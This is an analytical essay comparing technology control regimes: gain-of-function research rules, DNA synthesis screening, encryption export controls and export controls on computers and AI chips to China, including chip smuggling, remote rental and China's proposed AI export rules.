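News broke in 2011 that two teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" work argue that it helps scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics reply that one laboratory accident could start the pandemic the research is meant to prevent. An American advisory board first asked that key details not be published, then in 2012 supported publication of revised papers. Thirty-nine influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in the research, which ended up lasting a year.

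The government's own pause began in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and discovered forgotten vials of smallpox. The White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department began sending such proposals to a panel of officials. The panel reviewed only a handful in the following years. A broader policy, issued in 2024, gave universities more responsibility for identifying risky work. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy within 120 days.

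The replacement took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) denies federal money to research that could seriously harm society, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. Researchers must state in writing whether their work might qualify. A single independent body reviews borderline proposals and may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project does not qualify. Violators can lose federal funding for five years.

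The policy's deadlines run from October 2026 to January 2027, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies issue guidance and set up the new reviews. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In the same article, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, warns that the vague wording could make the policy too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to its strategy chief.

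The 2014 pause and the 2025 order both fit the hypothesis that regimes strengthen after shocks. The order followed years of argument over whether the Covid-19 virus came from a laboratory. But the rules keep changing. The 2026 policy replaces policies from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, so university safety offices have had to learn a new system about as often as their staff turns over. The RAC also changed its rules often, but it amended one document in public and could cite experiments that justified the changes. Nobody has found a comparably safe way to measure how dangerous an enhanced flu virus would be to people. The ban also does not cover privately funded work, and according to the policy, extending it to such work would take legislation.

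### Did a small community make Asilomar work?

People often attribute Asilomar's success to the field's small size. Its leaders knew one another, shared norms and could fit into one conference centre. This must have helped them agree quickly. It may also help explain why companies mostly followed the guidelines when they had no legal duty to, although fear of legislation also gave them a reason.

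The influenza researchers worked in an even smaller field, yet their pause lasted a year and led to no lasting agreement. They disagreed about whether the experiments were worth doing at all, and permanent restraint would have ended some researchers' main line of work. The biologists of 1974 gave up much less. Their moratorium covered only two kinds of experiment, the meeting came seven months after the letter, and everyone expected to resume.

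Even then, competition led some scientists to break the norms. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, and by its own account destroyed the results afterwards. The researcher who went to Italy and Israel in 1980 belonged to the same profession. A shared sense of duty can make each scientist unlikely to break a rule, but in a sizable field somebody probably will, as with the unilateralist's curse.

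The regime could tolerate defectors for two reasons unrelated to shared norms. American biologists depended so heavily on NIH grants that the agency could punish those who ignored it. The experiments also turned out to be fairly safe, so a breach did no harm. If the fears that led to Asilomar had been correct, one careless laboratory might have been enough to cause serious harm.

### Screening orders for DNA

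Professional norms matter less once people outside the profession can buy what they need. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised genetic material, and Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace today's controls to the reaction to that work. Most biologists order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which are a chokepoint because there are far fewer of them than laboratories. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is.

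Companies began screening voluntarily in the mid-2000s. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) was a first draft of official advice that companies could ignore. Screening costs money, so a firm that skips it can undercut one that screens, and *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists that cost among the barriers to wider adoption. In April 2024 the White House tried to use federal grants to encourage screening. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screened. The executive order of May 2025 also sent that framework back for revision.

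Its successor appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that funded researchers will have to use certified suppliers, whose screening systems the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test. Suppliers must verify customers and keep records for at least eight years, and the authorities will receive reports of flagged orders. The policy comes fully into force in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do the job.

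The policy does not cover private buyers. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would help close this gap, and many of the firms they would regulate want a law. In June the FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and by the heads of several AI companies, some of which restrict their own models because of biological risk. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that requirements for access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for a biosecurity funder, sets a goal of having more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030.

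Cheap local synthesis threatens the whole arrangement because benchtop machines let laboratories make their own DNA. Every owner of a machine might then need watching, not just the suppliers. The new policy requires new machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, which could work well because few companies make them. But Gronvall points out that this does nothing about the many machines already in use, for which the government only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. That gap should narrow as the old machines wear out, unless laboratories replace them with unscreened ones from countries without such a rule. Gronvall regards screening as necessary but only one measure among many, and would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in both natural and deliberate pandemics.

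## Export controls on encryption

The United States once tried to control encryption through the companies that sold it, much as it now tries to control synthetic DNA. But encryption is a mathematical procedure, and once someone writes it as a program, anyone with a computer can run it.

Encryption uses a secret number, the key, to turn a readable message into gibberish, and only someone with the right key can turn it back. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper's best option is to try every key. Computers store a key as a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

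Governments treated strong encryption as a weapon because reading other countries' messages had helped them win wars. The appeals court opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Fletcher, 1999) quotes a State Department official who feared that the spread of encryption would let foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their communications. American law therefore classed encryption as a munition and required exporters to have a licence.

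Around 1970 this restriction inconvenienced hardly anyone. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes post-war cryptography as almost entirely military, like nuclear energy. Signals-intelligence agencies such as America's National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ held most of the expertise. Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) that the only early buyers apart from governments were drug dealers.

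### How outsiders caught up

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to communicate secretly first had to share a key, usually by courier. Public-key cryptography removed that step. Each person has a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can read it.

GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography first. According to Columbia University's *nsam 160*, James Ellis had the idea in 1970, Clifford Cocks found a practical version in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another a few months later. GCHQ kept the work secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, who had no access to classified work, published a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. Outsiders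 had independently matched GCHQ's discoveries within two to four years.

GCHQ did not acknowledge until 1997 that it had invented public-key encryption first. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the NSA's history centre, describes how Diffie took Ellis to a pub in 1982 and suddenly asked how he had come to invent the technique. Ellis had already denied being a cryptographer, and by his own account he gave away practically nothing. Such discretion would have lowered the leak rate in Grimes's formula, but it could not keep the method secret, because the Stanford researchers had invented it independently.

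Commercial demand for encryption was also growing. IBM designed a cipher that the government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. Banks came to use it widely. The NSA had wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and compromised with IBM on 56. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the agency had weakened the standard. Corrigan-Gibbs calls his denial misleading in light of declassified documents.

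The NSA had less success with academics. In July 1977 one of its employees, J. A. Meyer, wrote to the engineering association that published Hellman's papers, warning that publication might break the law on arms exports. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised to defend Hellman, but warned that he could still go to jail if convicted. That October, with his students beside him on stage, Hellman presented their work himself because a tenured professor could better survive a long court case.

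Inman then sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, but his bill was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA's internal history. He settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers submitted papers for review before publication. The scheme lasted about a decade. The NSA had also reviewed and approved the grant application that paid for RSA, because its staff did not foresee where the work would lead.

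### The companies as a chokepoint

The NSA could not stop publication, but it could still influence what companies sold. An export licence for a munition took weeks or months and had to name the final customer. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and about half of those sales were abroad. Supporting two versions of a product was expensive, so many companies sold one version everywhere, with encryption weak enough to export. The export rules therefore weakened encryption inside the United States too, although no American law limited its use there.

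In 1992 the government agreed to fast approval for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, exchanged using public keys of up to 512 bits. (Public keys have to be longer because there are faster ways to break them than trying every possibility.) The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and described it as probably a political compromise. It took the aim of the controls to be delay, since senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign messages would eventually decline.

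The limit soon became hard to defend, as the dates show.

| Date | Export rule | Measured attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 40-bit keys for mass-market software | |
| Summer 1995 | | A French researcher finds a 40-bit key in 8 days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers |
| January 1996 | | An MIT undergraduate does the same in 8 days with one $83,000 computer |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit keys for companies that promise to develop products with a way to recover keys | |
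| July 1998 | | A purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 finds a 56-bit key in 56 hours |
| September 1998 | Government announces freer export of 56-bit products in general | |
| January 1999 | | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs find a 56-bit key in 22 hours 15 minutes |
| January 2000 | No key-length limit for most sales | |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built the machine used in the last two attacks. EFF reported that the machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second. At that speed, checking every 56-bit key would have taken about nine and a half days, so EFF was lucky to finish in 56 hours. Checking every 40-bit key would have taken about 12 seconds. EFF (1999) announced the faster result four months after the government had decided to let companies export 56-bit products more freely.

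Inman later explained that the NSA had wanted encryption that protected people and companies from everyone except a determined state. A fixed key length cannot do this for long, because the cost of computing falls until ordinary criminals can afford the attack. Adding bits puts almost no burden on the user, yet at the speed of EFF's machine, checking every 128-bit key would take about 10^20 years. In IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), seven experts hired by the software industry recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 for protection over twenty years. The industry wanted looser rules, but the later attacks supported the experts' advice.

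### PGP, Clipper and the courts

Free copying made the rules hard to enforce. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann but dropped the case in 1996 without explanation. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a book in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book.

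In 1993 the government tried to anticipate demand for encryption with a system called Clipper. Its 80-bit encryption allowed about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES, but federal agencies would hold a copy of each key, split into two parts, so that investigators could read messages. Buying it was voluntary, and few customers did. In this case commercial demand worked against the government, because customers could choose products whose keys it didn't hold.

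Foreign supply was a weaker force than the industry claimed. By March 1996 a software company's survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, but the company had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products whose brochures it had collected. The National Research Council's committee found that few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software, which is what most people use. In *International Cryptography*, Schneier (1999) ridiculed officials for first denying that foreign products existed and then dismissing them all as poor. He was right that the expertise was international. In 1996 the American company RSA Data Security announced a partnership with the Chinese government under which Chinese scientists would write new encryption software.

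In November 1996, President Clinton took most encryption off the munitions list and put its export under the Commerce Department, which regulates products with both civilian and military uses. His memorandum, *Encryption Export Policy* (White House, 1996), cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the importance of the market to the American economy. The memorandum still treated posting an encryption program online as an export unless the person posting it took precautions against foreign downloads.

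Daniel Bernstein challenged this kind of control in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley he had written an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to export the program, his academic paper about it, and even instructions in English. In May 1999 an appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing rules violated constitutional free speech protections. Judge Fletcher's majority opinion compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations. The government argued that source code can also operate a machine, but Fletcher thought it was still protected as speech. In September the court's chief judge withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). New export rules came out before that panel could meet, so the courts put pressure on the government without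 settling the question.

Commercial demand was probably decisive. By 1999 a bill to relax the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. The armed forces also wanted strong encryption in the commercial software they bought. The administration agreed to relax the controls that September. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to sell encryption of any key length to private customers almost anywhere, usually after a technical review. Programmers could publish free source code once they had told the bureau where to find it. Sales to foreign governments remained more restricted. European governments removed most of their own controls in June 2000, and the United States relaxed its rules again the next month to keep its companies competitive.

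### What the controls cost

The restrictions also harmed Americans. Netscape offered strong encryption in the boxed version of its web browser, but most people downloaded the weaker version because it was more convenient. Distributors of Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, often stripped out its encryption code to avoid breaking the export rules, even though the rules were supposed to exempt identity checks. One multinational had trouble using encryption at a customer support site in China because a Chinese company owned the site. Intruders then apparently copied its files.

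Some of the damage appeared fifteen years after the government stopped requiring weak encryption in exported products. Software for secure web connections had included weak "export-grade" options so that it could communicate with those products, and many programmers never removed them. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker make a browser and a website use 512-bit keys. Breaking one RSA key of that length took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. Roughly a third of websites with trusted security certificates still accepted such keys when researchers announced FREAK. There is no public evidence that criminals exploited either flaw on a large scale.

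### Failure or correction

The regime's attempt to keep strong encryption in a few hands failed within one human generation, since only 24 years separate Diffie and Hellman's paper from the rules of 2000. Diffie and Landau count from the start of the Cold War instead, and conclude that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years. The National Research Council's committee also thought the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, but it couldn't say by how much, because few Americans used encryption either, although they were free to.

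The other view is that ending the controls corrected a mistake. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances, and many critics of the government expected it to support the existing policy, but it concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Online banking and shopping now depend on the methods that the NSA wanted to contain. Inman came to regret his priorities. After thieves stole part of the design of the F-35 fighter, he said that if he could make the decision again, he would ask how quickly strong encryption could reach private companies. In December 2024, after hackers linked to China had broken into American telephone networks, the government's cybersecurity agency advised likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted messages, which people with access to the network cannot read.

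The evidence of harm is weaker than the warnings suggested. Inman found that people adopted encryption more slowly than he had expected, so foreign messages remained easier to read than the NSA had feared. Diffie and Landau report no evidence that encryption contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2018 the FBI admitted that it had overcounted the locked phones it could not open. It had claimed nearly 7,800 for the previous year, but an internal estimate was about 1,200.

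Encryption does, however, obstruct some criminal investigations, and ransomware gangs use public-key methods to lock victims' files, as in the 2017 attack that disrupted British hospitals. Export controls would hardly have stopped those gangs, because they needed only published mathematics. Intelligence losses are harder to assess because agencies keep them secret. Bomgardner writes that the NSA continued to do its job successfully, but the article is weak evidence of this because it comes from the agency's own history centre.

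The public evidence better supports the case for correction. Encryption mainly protects its users, so its spread helped people with something to protect far more than it helped those who meant harm. Ending a restriction on something useful mainly for attack might well have the opposite effect.

### Information that anyone could copy

Encryption doesn't depend on a material that governments can control, as they can control enriched uranium. Officials can inspect encryption hardware much as they inspect other munitions, but a disk containing encryption software looks like any other disk, and the internet lets people send the software without one. Before computers became cheap, the cost of using strong encryption and the lack of civilian demand did much to limit its use, though officials credited secrecy and licensing.

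Good encryption still required skill. The committee found a British product that accepted keys of a single character, and a foreign manual that suggested "billbum" as a key for a user named Bill. A similar lack of tacit knowledge delayed the nuclear weapons programmes of governments that already had the designs. This is less of a barrier with software, because a copied program, like a downloaded AI model, includes much of its authors' skill, so one competent team anywhere could supply everyone else.

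The controls affected ordinary customers most, because they used whatever encryption came with their software. Major foreign powers wrote their own, and the hostile states that the NSA most wanted to monitor were the most willing to pirate American programs.

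## Export controls on computers and AI chips

Computers are much harder to copy than encryption programs. Someone has to manufacture and ship each one, so a government with influence over the manufacturers should have a better chance of controlling who gets them. Western governments have tried this since 1949, first with machinery and computers for the Soviet bloc and now with the chips that train AI models.

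### CoCom and its successor

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was a body in Paris through which the United States and its allies kept useful technology from the Soviet Union. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* describes it as a gentlemen's understanding among Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland, with no treaty behind it. Its members kept common lists of embargoed goods. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask for an exception, which any other member could veto.

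Exceptions were routine. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study for Congress, tracks their number and volume and counts approved computer sales separately. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, the United States opposed nearly all exceptions for the Soviet Union for most of the next decade.

CoCom had a small staff and no inspectors, so it depended on each member to police its own companies. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, sold a Leningrad shipyard computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controllers. The sellers had told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler type that CoCom allowed. An employee of the trading company that handled the deal exposed the deception by writing to CoCom in 1985. American officials said the machines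 had helped make Soviet submarines quieter, though the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. Wrubel (2011), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, treats the case as evidence of CoCom's shortcomings and recommends ways to make the controls more effective.

Even so, CoCom seems to have done some good. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) write in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress, that CoCom's impact became clear when the Soviet bloc collapsed and outsiders saw how poor its technology was. But central planning probably explains much of that backwardness, and nobody can say how much was due to CoCom.

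The committee, CoCom, lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it, the 17 members agreed in November 1993 to end CoCom, and it closed on 31 March 1994. The new arrangement began in 1996 with 33 countries, including Russia. It targets no particular country, and each member decides for itself what to license. A member that refuses a sale has to report the refusal, but another member may then make the same sale.

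CoCom required unanimity to approve a sale, so the strictest member effectively set the policy. The Wassenaar Arrangement instead requires consensus to update its control lists, which lets a single objector block a new control. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that other members have accused Russia of doing this. Controls on a fast-moving technology need frequent updates, and Russia, one of the states that other members most want to restrain, can now veto them.

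### When ordinary computers reached the limit

Until about 1990 there were few supercomputers, and American firms made almost all of them. The US government measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export any above a set speed. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The third tier had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, according to testimony before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000). The table shows the speed above which a sale needed a licence. From 1996 the figures are for the third tier.

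| Decision | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS in 2004. That was 30 to 60 times the 1992 threshold for a supercomputer and three to six times the 1996 limit for military buyers. If officials had kept either figure, they would have had to license the export of ordinary office computers.

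Slow updates also wasted enforcement officials' time. A 1997 law required them to check how buyers in the third tier were using every exported computer above 2,000 MTOPS. By January 2002 about 700 checks were outstanding, some on machines that no longer needed a licence. The Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit. Some powerful computers did reach weapons laboratories. Russia's nuclear weapons centre at Sarov obtained 16 IBM machines without the required licences. A Chinese military institute bought a computer from a Hong Kong distributor, and that computer later went back to the United States.

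Faster chips only partly explain why the limit rose. It increased fifteenfold between July 1999 and January 2002, doubling every eight months, much faster than chips were improving. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the last increase. The president had told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would reach about 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early in 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies the president had named and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The forecast came from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had not tested it because, officials said, it lacked the resources. In 2001 the department received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one, so the licence requirement was hardly restricting trade.

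Defense Department officials admitted to GAO that the new limit was based on the market and the practicality of control, not on military uses. Yet 98 per cent of the department's own military computing needed no more than 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had already found that the 1996 relaxation relied on a Stanford study that lacked enough evidence for its conclusions.

The State Department conceded gaps in the justification but thought the decision was right, because buyers could link small computers into a cluster and get the power of a large one. GAO had concluded in December 2000 that clustering made the controls ineffective. By 2002, GAO was stressing that clusters were hard to operate, and a Defense Department study had found that they did not match a single large machine. The State Department was right about the direction of the technology, as nearly all of today's supercomputers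 are clusters. The controls therefore weakened both because ordinary machines improved and because officials stopped checking what the industry told them.

The other Wassenaar members accepted the American figure at the end of 2002. A year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), computers up to 190,000 MTOPS could be exported without a licence except to embargoed countries. In 2006 the Commerce Department adopted a new measure of computer performance and deleted the section of its regulations on high-performance computers, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records.

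### The rules for AI chips

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, whose combined computing power the industry calls "compute". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. By that measure, AI chips are a narrower chokepoint than equipment for making nuclear weapons.

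In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for chips sold to China that exceeded two limits, one on calculating speed and one on how fast a chip could exchange data with others. Nvidia, the leading designer, slowed the data exchange on its A100 chip and sold China the result as the A800. A year later the Commerce Department closed this loophole by dropping the data-exchange test. It now relied mainly on a limit of 4,800 for total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400.

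The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and, according to the Federal Register, a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, which are numerical parameters that the developers keep private. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Pillsbury describes companies having to decide for themselves how much risk to take. The Commerce Department did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026, so it remained law for eighteen months after that announcement.

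Selling AI chips to China became easier during 2025. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April and allowed it again that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December, President Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200, whose total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800 is more than three times the 2023 limit. Under the terms published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, officials consider each application for chips of this class individually instead of presuming refusal. An independent American laboratory must test samples of every shipment, and China may receive no more than half as many of a given chip as American customers do. A ratio like this stays useful longer than a fixed limit because the number of chips allowed changes with American sales.

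### Smuggled and rented chips

China has obtained far fewer chips through licensed sales than in other ways. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new policy, and that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, illustrates both routes. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was generally legal. When Nvidia audited the company at the American government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located nearly all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

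In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. A Bangkok firm in that case reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. Those servers would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. In most of the alleged smuggling cases, a little-known company orders and receives far more chips than it has any clear use for.

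Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so analysts infer the total. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though goods in transit and different customs categories can also cause such gaps. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip and its share of the cooling draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is between 750,000 and a million chips, or about twenty times the number of licensed H200s.

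The officials who enforce the controls had a part in this. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials, and that it held back a proposed trade blacklisting for months. The department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November, after the affair had become a public scandal.

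New rules had taken effect four days earlier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The department also extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American companies there. These rules fit the hypothesis that regimes strengthen after shocks, but they arrived four years after the first controls, and it is too early to know whether anyone will enforce them.

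### How far the controls have held China back

Estimates of the American lead in compute differ partly because they measure different things. Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) multiplies the performance of each company's chips by the number made, and concludes that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produces about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. The national gap is narrower because Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the analyst Dan Wang puts the American advantage at about seven to one, while Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine to one. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. It expects a ratio of six or seven to one in 2027 under loose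 controls, or twelve to one if smuggling and unlicensed rental ended and the H200 licences were withdrawn. The difference between these scenarios agrees with Grunewald's estimate, since removing half of China's compute would double the ratio.

These ratios do not isolate the effect of the controls, because American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese companies anyway. Chinese companies' efforts to get around the controls are better evidence that the controls limit their access to chips. Few firms would rent servers in Malaysia or deal with smugglers if they could order the same chips from Nvidia.

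Chinese models lag American ones by much less than the gap in compute would predict. Wang estimates that American laboratories lead by six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also puts the upper figure at nine months, and cites the controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one). Belfield's projection implies that the compute used in the largest training runs will grow about 3.7 times a year between 2023 and 2030. At that pace, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute should be about 18 months behind. The comparison is rough, because a country's total compute is not the same as its largest training run, but it suggests that Chinese developers make up at least half of the delay by other means, such as distillation, published research and more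 efficient methods.

### Time bought and substitutes encouraged

Supporters of the controls argue that even a short delay matters if AI is about to speed up its own development. Anthropic and others who want tighter rules think that the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute, and that it can slow its own work for safety only if China slows too. Somala and Bye expect the delay to last. They think Huawei will improve a great deal by 2030 but won't catch up with Nvidia, because export controls limit Huawei's main ways of increasing production.

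Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued the opposite. He says that if Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, they will fund the development of Chinese ones, and the United States will lose both the revenue and the influence that comes from being their supplier. China's government has discouraged companies from buying the chips that Washington permits. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports forecasts that domestic suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will take nearly the whole market. However, market share is weak evidence of whether substitution is working, because a country that cannot import chips would have a domestic share near 100 per cent even if it made very few. China had also been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022.

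Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much depends on the quantity that China can make. The figures are the ratio of American to Chinese compute.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looser controls, with rental through large American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Tight, well-enforced controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

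For any given pace of Chinese production, tight controls leave the United States further ahead. But if the controls caused Chinese production to grow quickly when it would otherwise have grown slowly, the ratio in 2030 would be five under either policy, and the United States would have gained a larger lead only for a few years. Whether the controls would then be worthwhile depends on how important those years are and how much harder China can try than it already does. Since China aims for self-reliance whatever the United States decides, the controls have probably added less to its effort than Huang suggests.

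### China as a keeper

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that developers would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, though foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

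China, which other keepers have tried to exclude for four years, is thus becoming a keeper itself. Washington controls chips and, since November, online access to them, but it has dropped its control on model weights. Beijing's draft covers models but not online access. China has reason to want foreigners to use its models, and Bresnick (2026) observes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

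Two countries that control a technology could restrict it more thoroughly than one could if they agreed on whom to exclude. The United States and Japan did this with supercomputers from 1984, when they were the only major makers. The agreement came under strain in 1993, when the United States raised its limit to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's consent and Japan would not go above 1,500. The United States and China disagree far more than those allies did, and each is mainly trying to exclude the other.

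### Does hardware last better than knowledge?

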